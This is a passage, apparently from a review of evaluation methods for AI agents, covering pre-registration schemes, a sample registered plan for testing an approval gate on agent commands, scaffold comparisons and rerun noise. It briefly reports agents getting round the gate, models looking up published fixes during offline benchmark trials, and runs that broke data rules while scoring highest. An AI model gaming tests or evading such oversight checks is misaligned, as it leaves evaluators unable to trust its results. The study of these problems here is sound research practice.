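Vaccaro ran a simulation to show how far the choices can move a result. It tested anchoring, the tendency of people to let an irrelevant number pull their estimates towards it, which is one of the best-replicated effects in research on human judgement. The simulation covered every combination of nine models from three families, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and a sensible answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, for a total of 2,430 specifications.

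Each specification produced an anchoring index, which is zero if the anchor had no effect, positive if the estimates moved towards it and negative if they moved away. People typically score between 0.3 and 0.6, while the models' scores ran from clearly negative to above 1. A researcher could therefore have reported human-like anchoring, no anchoring or reverse anchoring, each from a defensible design. She could even have picked three models from different families that agreed and presented them as a robustness check.

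The extremes somewhat exaggerate the problem, because the highest and lowest of 2,430 noisy estimates would lie far apart even if every specification had the same true effect. Some of the variation is presumably real, since models may anchor on one question and not another, and finding that out is a result in itself. Vaccaro offers the simulation as an illustration and makes no claim about whether language models anchor.

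Of the six factors, only the outlier rule is a choice of analysis in the usual sense. The other five define 1,215 different experiments, so a plan that fixed only the statistics would let a researcher choose any of them.

### Vaccaro's template

Vaccaro proposes a registration form with fields for the model, prompts, settings, budgets, exclusions, judge, primary outcome and test. In its most distinctive part, researchers disclose their pilot work, including the models they tried during development. Readers should know if a researcher went through fifteen prompts, because the fifteenth may have been kept for giving the expected answer. Trying that many is not necessarily wrong, since prompts need development.

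The form also covers robustness checks. Researchers who want to claim that a finding holds across models must name all the models in advance and report the results for every one, because three successes out of three are much better evidence than three out of six with the failures left out. They can also register a set of prompts and models with a rule for combining the results, which partly answers the complaint that any single choice of prompt and model is arbitrary.

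Researchers can't make some decisions until they have data, so the form lets them register a rule for making those decisions. In Vaccaro's example, the researcher adds 500 tokens of context if pilot accuracy is below 20% and uses harder questions from a backup set if it is above 90%. Finally, researchers attest that they have not started collecting data.

### Where registration falls in PREP-Eval

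*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, covers the whole evaluation project, from deciding its purpose to archiving its results. They adapted the structure from a standard data-mining procedure and designed it particularly for small and medium-sized teams. The protocol has six phases: goals, design, project plan, data collection, analysis and review. At the end of the third phase, the evaluator registers the plan, publicly or privately, in a repository that time-stamps it. At the end of the sixth, the evaluator files a final report next to the plan and explains every deviation.

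Carro and colleagues place pilots in the fourth phase, after registration, and let the evaluator change the protocol in response. In Vaccaro's scheme, most piloting comes before registration and the researcher discloses it. Carro and colleagues' order puts the pilot itself on record, but the registered plan may differ from the one the team eventually ran, and readers then have to piece the final version together from notes. A second registration after the pilot would solve this, and the protocol is flexible enough to allow it.

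A more serious weakness is in the fifth phase, where the evaluator explores the data before running the planned analysis and may revise the plan if something unexpected turns up. The evaluator has to record the reason, but the results can still influence the choice of test, so readers should treat any analysis revised at this stage as exploratory. Carro and colleagues consider deviations "completely acceptable" if the evaluator can explain them clearly. This is a lenient standard, because a researcher who has seen the data can usually find an explanation.

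The protocol is demonstrated on six cases. Five are existing studies fitted to it afterwards, and the sixth is hypothetical. In one of the five, Casper and colleagues searched for prompts that make GPT-3 produce false statements. The reconstructed plan has a target of more than 70% false completions, and the study reached 74%. According to the plan's "pre-registration repository" entry, nobody registered it publicly. Without a dated record, a reader cannot tell whether the target came before the result.

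### What Evaluation Cards ask about registration

Reuel and colleagues' cards are web pages that show readers what is publicly known about a benchmark or a model's scores and what is missing. The cards are based on a longer checklist, drawn from a review of 52 papers, that includes several questions on registration.

One item on the checklist is whether the developers registered their design before they built the evaluation. The other two schemes put less weight on this stage, but it matters because someone who builds a set of tasks while watching an agent attempt them can drop those with inconvenient results. Another item is whether the evaluators registered their hypotheses, thresholds and expected results after building the test but before using it. The checklist also covers time-stamped records of departures from the plan, and hashes of plans that have to stay secret.

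The cards record very little of this. Reuel and colleagues deliberately left out decisions made before or during a run, such as pilots and protocol commitments, because evaluators have rarely been willing to fill in extra forms. The database has a field for a link to a pre-registration, but in June 2026 it was empty for all 635 benchmarks. Some evaluations may still have been pre-registered, since the cards draw mostly on leaderboards and automated records, which would not be expected to include such a link. Either way, a reader who starts from a published score has no easy way to find a plan, if one exists.

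Reuel and colleagues registered a protocol for their own literature review. They disclose in the methods section that they excluded one foreign-language paper, although the protocol had no rule for doing so. In the reporting checklist at the end of the same paper, however, they state that the manuscript describes no amendments to the protocol. Excluding one paper out of hundreds hardly matters here, but they would have caught the mismatch if they had kept a single list of departures from the protocol.

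### What the three schemes leave open

For the approval-gate team, Vaccaro's template is the most useful starting point because it is the most specific about models and prompts. But it was designed for behavioural experiments, and the team would have to add details of the people who approve commands. PREP-Eval better covers the reasons for an evaluation, the resources it needs and what might go wrong. Carro and colleagues acknowledge, however, that it is less suited to studies of how people perform with AI, and they advise against using it for very short timelines, purely exploratory work and routine tests. Evaluation Cards cannot replace a registration, though they could eventually help readers find one.

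None of the three settles who should check a plan against the finished report. Carro and colleagues leave open who would receive and manage registrations, and how to handle proprietary or dangerous information. Vaccaro would give part of the job to conferences, journals and funders, which could ask authors whether they registered and, if not, why.

None of the three papers describes an evaluation that anyone registered under its scheme before running it, and Reuel and colleagues write of linking their cards to PREP-Eval "once such systems are implemented". Pre-registration in general is further along. According to Carro and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in 2024 that it pre-registers evaluations and finds that this speeds up its work. This is some evidence, though self-reported, against the objection that registration must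 slow a team down.

### Running the experiment first

A researcher can run an agent experiment, see that it works and register it the same day. An attestation that registration came first makes discovery more embarrassing, but outsiders will rarely find out.

The registration is worthless if the researcher presents her earlier runs as the registered experiment. But if she runs the experiment again on new tasks, the result is a fair test of the configuration she registered, no matter how many others she tried first. The search still limits what she can claim, because the gate may work only with the prompt she kept.

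The pilot and the main experiment should use different tasks. New runs on the same tasks are a weaker safeguard, because an agent that happened to avoid trouble on them once will often avoid it again, especially at a low temperature. The new result then partly repeats the old one. Ideally, someone outside the team would write or sample the main set after registration, so that the team could not have run the experiment beforehand.

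Carro and colleagues suggest another defence, which is to have reviewers comment on the plan. If the reviewers require even a minor change, a team that has already finished can't simply submit its old results. A team testing agents could quickly rerun everything under the revised plan, but readers would then at least have runs that came after the plan.

### Losing the model halfway

A provider can withdraw or update a model during a study. If the team has finished the ungated arm and half of the gated one, continuing with a new version would mix up the effect of the gate with that of the update. Looking at the results before deciding whether to continue would be worse.

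Evaluators can plan for a model's sudden withdrawal in the first phase of PREP-Eval, where they list risks and a contingency for each. The best precaution is to run each task with and without the gate back to back, in random order, so that a withdrawal leaves a smaller but still balanced experiment. Vaccaro also encourages researchers to keep complete logs of a proprietary model's inputs and outputs, since those may be all that a later team can examine.

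### Keeping the test secret

Publishing the tasks along with the plan can spoil the test, because they may end up in the training data of later models, and an agent with web access could find them during an episode. A detailed plan for testing dangerous abilities might also help someone misuse those abilities.

A private registration keeps the tasks secret for a while, but outsiders then have to trust that the plan exists. It is better for the team to publish a hash of its task files, keep the files private and later show them to an auditor, who recomputes the hash and checks that it matches. A team could still cheat by preparing five versions of the files, posting each hash in a different place and revealing only the convenient version. The hash should therefore go in the same public entry as the rest of the plan, which should contain only one hash. Most of a plan is safe to publish because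 the scoring rule, exclusions and stopping rule seldom reveal the tasks.

### A plan for the approval gate

The registered plan for the approval gate might look like this, with the full prompts and scoring script attached. The details are invented.

| Item | What the team registers |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | The gate reduces realized violations in this configuration. |
| Pilot runs | The team ran 40 episodes on 20 tasks that are not in the main set. It tried two models and three wordings of the notice about the gate. It had the hypothesis before the pilot. |
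| Model and settings | Both arms use the version dated 1 September 2026, through the provider's interface, at temperature 1. |
| Prompts | The arms share one prompt, except for a two-sentence notice about the gate in the gated arm. The claim therefore covers the gate and notice together. |
| Tasks and order | The agent attempts 100 server-maintenance tasks once in each arm. The two attempts run back to back on fresh copies of the server, in random order. |
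| Budget | Each episode allows 60 model calls and 30 minutes. The clock stops while a reviewer decides. |
| Reviewers | Four engineers from outside the team take turns. They know that a trial is under way. If nobody answers within ten minutes, the gate refuses the command. |
| Primary outcome | The team counts episodes in which a command deletes data, changes access rights or sends files outside the company, takes effect, and was not part of the task. Commands that a reviewer approved count, and so do commands that got round the gate. |
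| Scoring | The attached script reads the server logs. Two engineers settle unclear cases from logs without arm labels or approval records, and a third breaks ties. No model acts as judge. |
| Retries and refusals | The scaffold retries a failed request up to three times if the model has produced no output. A refusal counts as an episode without a violation and as an unfinished task. |
| Exclusions | The team discards and repeats an episode only if the server fails before the agent's first command. |
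| Analysis | The team applies McNemar's exact test, which uses the tasks where the two arms had different outcomes, two-sided at the 5% level. It also reports attempted violations and finished tasks, with 95% intervals. Any breakdown by type of task is exploratory. |
| Stopping | The team stops after 100 tasks and does not compare the arms before then. If the provider withdraws or changes the model, the team stops, analyses the completed pairs and calls the study incomplete. |
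| Publication | The plan is public from the day of registration, except for the task files, whose hash it includes. The team publishes the result whatever it is, with one dated list of departures and the original analysis beside any revised one. |

The weakest part of the plan is the number of tasks. If the gate really cuts violations from 12% to 8%, an experiment of this size will miss the effect far more often than detect it. The team should either run many more episodes or commit now to calling a non-significant result inconclusive.

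## Why scaffolds built on one base model are hard to compare

Even when two scaffolds run on the same base model, a difference in their results can be hard to interpret, because "scaffold A beats scaffold B" can refer to a design idea, a specific piece of software, or a product that people install. A fair test of one of these can be an unfair test of another. A team can't decide which differences between the arms to remove until it has chosen its estimand, the exact quantity that the comparison is meant to estimate.

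### A design, an implementation or a product

A team might claim that agents do better when they write a full plan before acting. This claim is about architecture, meaning how a scaffold organises the model's work, whoever writes the code. To test it, the team should build two versions from the same code with the same tools, differing only in when the agent plans. If a scaffold has several components, researchers can switch each one on and off. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) covers all 32 combinations of five components on a small model answering questions, and each component's effect was roughly the same whichever others were present. The approval-gate experiment is a test of this kind with a single component.

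One implementation is weak evidence about an architecture, because people can implement the same design well or badly. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) compiles results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues that an agent has to fix. Four different scaffolds running Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 50.8% and 53.6%, while SWE-agent solved 33.6% in one version and 49.0% in another with added tools. This suggests that implementation matters more than architecture, but some of the gap of about 15 points between the SWE-agent versions may come from a difference in models. The 33.6% entry is labelled 20240620, the version tag of the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Anthropic released an updated model under the same name later that year. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of coding agents' source code, omits benchmark scores because they mix the effects of architecture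 with those of prompts, iteration limits, cost caps and the default choice of model.

If the claim is about one implementation, its prompts are part of what the team is testing, so equalising them across scaffolds would be a mistake. The team holds the model, tasks, machine and budget constant, and the result applies to that version of the code.

Someone choosing a product wants to know how it performs as installed. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, compared five scaffolds as shipped, since a common prompt would have tested configurations that nobody ships. They accept that, as a result, they can't trace a difference between two scaffolds to one design decision. Task success is also only part of a product's value. *Harness Engineering* (2026) lists features that coding benchmarks do not reward, including protection against destructive actions and recovery from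 errors. A product could score slightly lower because it is more careful with the user's files.

### Steps, tokens and time

A limit on how long an agent may work can decide the result of a comparison. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) reports a test in which a model fine-tuned for SWE-agent had to write missing methods in a large software project. The model scored 66.57 without a scaffold. Inside the scaffold, it scored 39.62 with a limit of 10 steps and 63.51 with a limit of 75. A researcher who tested only the 10-step limit would have concluded that the scaffold lowered the model's score by 27 points, when most of that loss came from the limit.

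Giving two scaffolds the same number of steps does not make their budgets equal, because one may do in a single step what the other does in five. Equal token limits can also constrain one scaffold more than another. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), the model Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in a scaffold called Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent. A token limit that Pi rarely reached could stop many of mini-SWE-agent's runs before they finished.

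Money is probably the best common unit for a buyer comparing scaffolds, though it makes the result depend on current prices. In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026) ran seven scaffolds on 350 software issues with a one-hour limit per issue. On DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Hermes Agent solved 81.7% for $36 in total and GenericAgent solved 71.5% for $12. Neither is better in general, and reporting only the success rates hides the trade-off between success and cost. Where funds allow, the most informative report gives each scaffold's success rate at several budgets.

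The team also has to decide how to score a run that hits its time limit. Wang and Huang's study shows how much this can matter. They ran five scaffolds, including their own, Mingbird, on 18 office and research tasks with four small models. Each run received a score from 0 to 1 for the files it left behind. Every scaffold had the same time limit for a given task and model.

In 58 runs, the agent reached the limit after writing at least one of the required files. Wang and Huang first scored these runs as zero, then rescored them based on the files. With the 3.7-billion-parameter model, Mingbird leads Pi by 0.762 to 0.714 when these runs count as zero, but Pi leads by 0.869 to 0.841 after rescoring. Neither gap is distinguishable from zero, so the data do not show which scaffold is better at that size. Rescoring also raises a third scaffold, OpenCode, from 0.000 to 0.188. Counting the runs as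 zero makes sense for a user with a deadline, while rescoring is more useful to a researcher who wants to know whether the scaffold gets the work done at all. Wang and Huang sensibly report both sets of scores and disclose that the rescoring was not in their plan.

### Who tuned what, and for which model

Developers improve a scaffold by reading failed runs and fixing the causes, so comparing a scaffold that had months of this work with one that had an afternoon partly compares effort. Zheng and colleagues' study incidentally measures this effect. One of their seven entries, Meta-Harness, started as GenericAgent, and an automated process then rewrote it using feedback from the same 350 issues in the final test. This raised its success rate by 2.8 points on one model, 3.4 on another and 6.6 on the third. Zheng and colleagues warn that these gains are not evidence of superiority in a fair comparison,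 and an unknown share of them would disappear on new issues.

The imbalance is harder to see when researchers compare their own scaffold with other people's. Mingbird had the highest mean score at all four model sizes under the zero rule. Wang and Huang built it for small models on Windows computers, whereas two of its rivals are products designed around strong models. The 18 test tasks also match one for one the tasks they used during development, though the files and checks are new. They disclose this, and none of it is improper, but the result applies to Mingbird under the conditions it was built for.

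They also describe four comparisons between Mingbird and the scaffold goose, one per model, as "pre-registered", and two survived correction for multiple testing. However, they fixed the hypotheses and estimators "before the ladder's second rung started", when they had already begun collecting data with the first model.

Developers can also fit a scaffold to a particular model, or train a model inside a particular scaffold. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) tests one model in R2E-Gym, the scaffold used in its training, and also uses a scaffold written for the study to ensure that no model had trained in it. Comparing the two scaffolds on that model alone would favour R2E-Gym because of the training, an advantage that would not carry over to other models. The same problem may be present whenever a company's model does best in the company's own scaffold. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set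 of software issues, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% in a standardised scaffold and 55.4% in Anthropic's Claude Code. Claude Code may be a better scaffold in general, or it may be better for Claude, and a test on Claude alone can't show which.

### The connection to the benchmark

An adapter is the code that connects a scaffold to a benchmark. It passes the task to the scaffold and collects the answer, and a poor adapter can make a good agent score badly.

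Zheng and colleagues tested OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold, with the model GLM 5.1 and two adapters. With the minimal adapter, the model wrote its changes as a patch, a text format in which a wrong line number can make the whole answer unusable. With the full adapter, the model edited the files and the adapter then generated the patch. OpenClaw solved 19.3% of the issues with the minimal adapter and 71.2% with the full one, averaged over three runs each.

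With the minimal adapter, 69.1% of the patches could not be applied to the software. Among the issues where the patch could be applied, OpenClaw solved about 63%, not far below its rate with the full adapter. The model and scaffold could evidently fix most of the bugs but could not reliably write the patch format. A researcher who tested a rival scaffold with a full adapter and OpenClaw with the minimal one would have found a difference of about 50 points, caused almost entirely by the adapters.

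Smaller faults of this sort are easy to miss. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, two of the three scaffolds gave the agent a different version of Node from the one the grader used, and the mismatch crashed the grader in 13 trials. Wang and Huang found that the shell rejected a badly written folder path in 11 of Pi's 18 runs with the smallest model, and nine of those 11 left no files. These failures count against Pi if the aim is to estimate how well it works as a product on that Windows computer, but they are weak evidence about its architecture.

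### When the better scaffold depends on the model

Removing all of these confounds would still not guarantee a result that holds across models, because a scaffold can help one model and hinder another, which statisticians call an interaction. In *SA-Bench*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write the code described in 30 research papers and scored the code's faithfulness to the papers from 0 to 1. BasicAgent is a simple loop with a few tools, and PaperCoder makes the model plan and analyse before it writes.

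| Model | BasicAgent | PaperCoder | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.081 | 0.197 | +0.116 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.268 | 0.241 | −0.027 |

If scaffold and model did not interact, the changes for GPT-4o and DeepSeek would be equal. They differ by 0.143, which is larger than either change. The average, about +0.045, matches neither model's change. DeepSeek's loss is small and could be chance, but a buyer using DeepSeek would have no reason to expect a gain close to GPT-4o's.

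An interaction between scaffold and model matters more when it changes the order of the scaffolds than when it changes only the size of their effects. If a scaffold helps every model but helps some more, developers can still recommend it to everyone. In Zheng and colleagues' study, Hermes Agent came first on all three models, although its lead over a scaffold called nanobot ranged from 2.1 to 10.3 points. When the order reverses, as it may in the table above, no single scaffold is best for every model.

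Hu and colleagues suggest that PaperCoder gives weak models structure they lack but displaces strategies that strong models already have. This explanation is plausible and implies that scaffolds will matter less as models improve. Another researcher had registered that prediction for a different task before collecting his data.

### Starace's registered comparison

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested three scaffolds on five models: Anthropic's Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. GAIA is a set of questions that require an assistant to browse the web, read files and reason over several steps. The first scaffold, ReAct, alternates between reasoning and tool calls. The second uses the same model in three roles: a planner, an actor and a rater that reviews progress. The third has the model write a complete plan without tools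 and then carry it out.

Starace had registered four hypotheses. He used 53 easier questions (Level 1) and 86 harder ones (Level 2), with three attempts at each, and completed 5,907 of the 6,255 planned runs.

| Registered prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| At least one model shows a gap of 10 points or more between its best and worst scaffold at Level 1. | Supported. Haiku's gap was 23 points. |
| The strongest models show smaller gaps. | Rejected. Opus gained more than most other models from the two planning scaffolds. |
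| The three-role scaffold beats ReAct at Level 2 but not at Level 1. | Partly supported. The Level 2 advantage appeared for Anthropic's models but was not clear for the other two. |
| Planning first helps most on questions with attached files. | Rejected, though only 16 questions had suitable files. |

For the second hypothesis, he fitted a mixed-effects logistic regression, which models the log-odds of a correct answer from the scaffold, the model and the level, and lets each question have its own difficulty. When he added terms that let each scaffold's effect vary by model, the fit improved by far more than chance would explain (χ² = 82.95 on 8 degrees of freedom, p < 0.0001). The regression probably overstates the certainty of this result somewhat, because it doesn't account for questions that happen to suit one scaffold.

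Starace's headline figure, a 28-point gap for Opus at Level 2 between ReAct (56%) and the three-role scaffold (84%), depends on excluding failed runs. Anthropic's service returned a web-fetching error that the testing software could not read, which caused many runs to fail, mostly in the two planning scaffolds. Counting those runs as wrong answers reduces the gap to 14 points. Excluding them assumes that they resembled the rest, which is doubtful because they failed while fetching web pages. ReAct used a different browsing tool, so its attempts at the same questions stayed in. Fourteen points is the safer figure, and it is still larger than many of the differences between models that people treat as progress.

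The registered plan specified the same tools for all three scaffolds, but Starace ran ReAct with its original set, which had a full web browser and no text editor. Comparisons with ReAct therefore mix the effects of architecture and tools. The other two scaffolds had identical tools, and Opus performed almost equally well with both. In the regression that excludes failed runs, its odds of a correct answer with these scaffolds were about 3.3 and 3.6 times its odds with ReAct (differences of 1.20 and 1.29 in log-odds). The large effect for Opus appears only where the tools also differed. The Haiku results are better evidence that architecture matters. At Level 1, Haiku answered only 22.6% of questions correctly with the plan-first scaffold, clearly below its results with either of the others.

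He also switched off the models' extended reasoning to save money, although the plan was to keep it on, and he never ran the planned check on GAIA's secret test questions. He discloses all these departures.

### Whether the scaffold matters more than the model

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that on long tasks, among leading models of similar ability, scores often vary at least as much with the scaffold as with the model. Drawing on control theory, they reason that because the scaffold constructs everything the model sees, it also determines how the agent notices and recovers from errors. If they are right, a leaderboard that ranks models without disclosing their scaffolds is really ranking combinations of model and scaffold.

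They tested the claim with three models in three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They ran each configuration twice, with a limit of 50 steps. The minimal scaffold has no retries, checks or context compression. The second adds compression and retries, and the third adds checks and recovery. The figures are percentages of tasks solved.

| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
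| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

The variance of a model's scores across scaffolds averages 18.48, which is 7.80 times the average variance of a scaffold's scores across models (2.37).

The experiment shows convincingly that the added features helped, since every model improved at both steps. The ratio is much less informative because it depends on the choice of models and scaffolds. Zhang and colleagues picked models that were close together on a leaderboard and scaffolds that ranged from bare to fully equipped. They do not claim the ratio is universal, and they say nobody yet has a standard way to measure how different two scaffolds are.

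They also count six reversals in the ranking of the models, out of nine combinations of a pair of models with a pair of scaffolds. Ranking three equally good models by chance would produce 4.5 reversals on average. Two of the six depend on Kimi's lead of half a point over GPT-5.4 in the second scaffold, which is one solved attempt in 200. The scaffolds finished in the same order on all three models, which is more useful to know when comparing scaffolds.

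In a larger experiment, by contrast, the model mattered more than the scaffold. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* tested three models in three scaffolds on 642 tasks. The model explained 2.7% of the variation in whether an attempt succeeded, and the scaffold explained 0.3%. Most of the rest came from the tasks or was unexplained. One of the scaffolds, mini-SWE-agent, is deliberately minimal, so a bare scaffold is not always a handicap. The two studies may disagree because they varied different features. Zhang and colleagues added compression, retries, checks and recovery, whereas the other two scaffolds in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Pi and OpenCode, add tools for reading, searching and editing files and drop mini-SWE-agent's 30-second limit on each command. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) also found that the scaffold had a small average effect on safety benchmarks, although the effect varied considerably between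 benchmarks.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, offer a better way to frame the question. They analysed about 30,000 agent runs from 22 benchmarks and asked how reliable a ranking is for a stated purpose. For ranking models across scaffolds, their measure is

reliability = M / (M + MT/t + MS/s + R/(t × s)),

where M is the variance due to lasting differences between models, MT is the variance from models suiting particular tasks, MS is the variance from models suiting particular scaffolds, R is the remainder, t is the number of tasks and s is the number of scaffolds. A value of 1 means that the ranking would hold up perfectly under new tasks and scaffolds.

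Adding tasks shrinks only the terms that contain t, the number of tasks, so even with unlimited tasks, reliability can't exceed M / (M + MS/s). If M and MS are equal and the benchmark uses two scaffolds, this ceiling is two thirds. In the actual data, unlimited tasks would have raised reliability by at most 0.097. Rankings of fixed model-scaffold pairs were very reliable (0.935 to 0.994), but the reliability of rankings of models alone ranged from 0.148 to 0.841.

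The same algebra applies to scaffolds with the roles swapped. If scaffolds differ in general as much as they differ in their fit to particular models, testing on one model gives a ceiling of one half, even with a million tasks. The team would learn precisely which scaffold is better on that model, but it would need to test more models to learn which is better in general.

Hardy and colleagues had only two or three scaffolds for each of the nine benchmarks that supplied most of their data, so their estimates of scaffold effects rest on a small sample. Such estimates also depend on the choice of statistical model. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) fitted eight versions of its model to the same data because no single version was uniquely right.

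### What papers disclose

Readers can correct for some of these problems if they know what the researchers ran. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, began their audit after trying to reconcile two scores for the same model on the same benchmark that were about ten points apart. They scored eight papers that introduced agent benchmarks and four that introduced older, non-agent ones. They gave each paper 0, 0.5 or 1 for disclosing the benchmark's version, the scaffold and environment, the model settings, the cost, and the reasons for failures.

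The agent papers' overall scores averaged 0.38, and the older papers' averaged 0.66. None of the eight agent papers reported what it cost to run the models, and none identified its software environment precisely enough for someone else to retrieve the identical one. In Moghadasi and Ghaderi's table, the agent papers averaged 0.44 in the scaffold category, which does not apply to the older papers. Leaving that category out would lower the agent papers' overall average to 0.36, so Moghadasi and Ghaderi's suggestion that it pulled the average down is wrong.

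This audit is a pilot with one auditor. Its text gives all eight agent papers 0.5 for identifying the benchmark, but its table gives one, AgentBench, a full point. Several of the papers are years old, and a paper that introduces a benchmark may disclose less about scaffolds than one that compares scaffolds. The finding about cost is the firmest because it needs little judgement. It means that readers of those papers cannot check whether budgets matched.

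Zhang and colleagues want every leaderboard submission to include a card describing the scaffold's tools, context policy, retry rules, checks and permissions. This takes little effort and is worth doing, but disclosing a difference in setup doesn't correct for it. If one card lists a 10-step limit and another a 75-step limit, readers know that the scores aren't comparable, but still don't know which scaffold is better.

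### Fixing everything, or letting each scaffold run at its best

One approach is to hold as much as possible constant, including the tools, prompts and limits. Any difference in results then has few possible causes, which is necessary for a claim about architecture. But the shared settings may suit one scaffold better than another. A short prompt written for a simple loop might give a three-role scaffold too little guidance, and the experiment would then measure how well each design works under the shared settings.

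The alternative is to let each scaffold's developers choose its settings. This matches how people use scaffolds, but it rewards whoever spent longest on tuning and makes leakage from the test tasks more likely. The result also goes out of date whenever a developer changes a prompt.

Zheng and colleagues fixed the model, task description, starting files, time limit, and method of collecting and scoring patches, but let each scaffold keep its own system prompt, tools, memory and stopping rule. This middle course works well for comparing implementations, though they still had to make choices that could favour one scaffold over another. For example, they capped runs at 300 turns "where supported", so scaffolds without a turn limit setting had only the time limit.

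Tests of governance interventions such as the approval gate should usually start by holding everything else fixed. But an agent whose prompts were written for unrestricted access may waste time on commands that the gate will block. If the company would rewrite the prompts before using the gate, the team should add a third arm with the gate and the new prompts, and a fourth with the new prompts alone.

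The fairest way to compare rival scaffolds is to give each developer the same development tasks and the same number of tuning runs, then freeze the code and test it on new tasks. Researchers can also run the default versions on those new tasks. If a scaffold wins with its default settings but loses after equal tuning, it suits a buyer who won't adjust anything but not a company with engineers available to tune it.

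## Telling a scaffold effect from the noise of a rerun

An agent's score changes when someone reruns it unchanged, so a comparison can give the wrong answer even with matched budgets, working adapters and equally tuned scaffolds. If one scaffold solves 33% of a benchmark's tasks and another solves 31%, a reader needs to know how often two runs of the second scaffold would differ by at least two points.

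### Why an unchanged agent scores differently

Much of the variation comes from sampling. At any temperature above zero, each token is chosen partly at random and affects the tokens after it. A chatbot will often give the same answer in different words, but an agent may run a different command and then build on different output.

At temperature zero the software always picks the most likely token, but runs still differ. Servers process many requests together and split the arithmetic across processors, which can change the order of the additions and therefore how the results round. Occasionally the rounding determines which of two tokens with nearly equal probabilities is picked.

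In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus ran the model Qwen3-32B twice at temperature zero on the task of adding a method to Django, a web framework. The model's reasoning was identical for the first 93 tokens. Then one run continued "Let me search for the Paginator class", searched a single file, put the new method in the wrong place and failed. The other continued "Let me check the Django source code", searched the whole directory and solved the task.

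The study ran each combination of three models, two scaffolds and two temperatures ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. In each of the twelve combinations, the best run beat the worst by between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points. The standard deviation, roughly how far a single run typically falls from the average, was between 0.7 and 1.8 points. The abstract describes standard deviations above 1.5 points "even at temperature 0", but the paper's table shows this for three of the six combinations at that temperature.

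Setting the temperature to zero did not lower the standard deviation for any combination of model and scaffold. It cut one model's average score from 31.4% to 20.4%, so a team that uses it to get steadier results may test a worse agent whose scores vary just as much. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against changing the temperature to reduce noise, for much the same reason.

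The amount of noise depends on the benchmark. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 3.99 points across ten evaluations of one unchanged scaffold on 20 puzzle games. In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026), where models only had to write correct function calls, the difference between two reruns had a standard deviation of 0.28 to 1.1 points. The total score can also stay steady while the set of solved tasks changes a lot between runs. Six reruns of the original *SWE-agent* (2024) averaged 17.94% with a standard deviation of 0.49, but the agent solved 32.67% of the tasks at least once.

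Scores also depend on the computers that run the agents. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) puts the effect of infrastructure settings at several percentage points, sometimes more than the gap between the top models on a leaderboard. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, have since recalibrated each task's time, processor and memory limits, and agents now hit fewer timeouts and errors. If a team runs one scaffold on a busy server and another on a quiet one, repeating each run on the same server won't reveal the servers' effect on the scores.

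### The best of ten

Suppose a team runs its scaffold ten times and publishes the highest score. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the highest of ten lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, that is

1.54 × 1.5 ≈ 2.3 points.

A team that compares the best of its ten runs with a single run of a rival scaffold should therefore expect to win by 2.3 points even if the two scaffolds are identical. With the best of three runs, the expected lead is about 1.3 points. Averaging the ten runs instead requires no more runs and gives a standard error of about 0.5 points.

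The highest-scoring run may also be one that broke the rules. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, and ran six combinations of scaffold and model 52 times each. Ten of the 312 runs broke the rules on which data the program could use, and those ten included the seven highest scores in the study.

Automatic tuning can repeatedly mistake noise for improvement. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (Zeng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) examined methods in which a program proposes changes to an agent's prompts, stored skills or code, and the method keeps whichever version scores highest. Some of the proposed versions were better, but on Terminal-Bench, one test run per version picked the better of two candidates only 49.7% of the time. As a result, the scores rose from round to round while the agents did not improve.

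Zeng and colleagues also collected 171 published results from nine papers on such methods. The new method led its strongest rival by a median of 3.4 points. Only 6 of the results averaged more than one tuning run, and none included an estimate of variance. To detect a true lead of 3.4 points reliably, researchers would need about 5 tuning runs per method on a spreadsheet benchmark and 23 on Terminal-Bench. These comparisons have two sources of noise, because each tuning run produces a different agent and each agent's score varies when it is rerun. A comparison of two finished scaffolds has only the second.

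### Seven models, three scaffolds and a rerun

Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much reruns vary, but did not compare that variation with the effect of changing the scaffold. Liu and Han made that comparison in *What Does a Harness Buy? Tokens, Mostly*, from October 2026. They ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode (an open-source coding agent), and reran every model in at least one of the three.

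Liu and Han divided SWE-bench Verified into the 45 tasks that human annotators expected to take longest, an hour or more each, and 447 of the remaining tasks. They dropped eight tasks because the tests need a public website and the agents worked offline. In early trials with web access, the DeepSeek and Qwen models had looked up the published fix in 312 of 439 attempts, so Liu and Han discarded those results.

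The table gives the number of hard tasks passed in each run, out of 45 unless marked.

| Model | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
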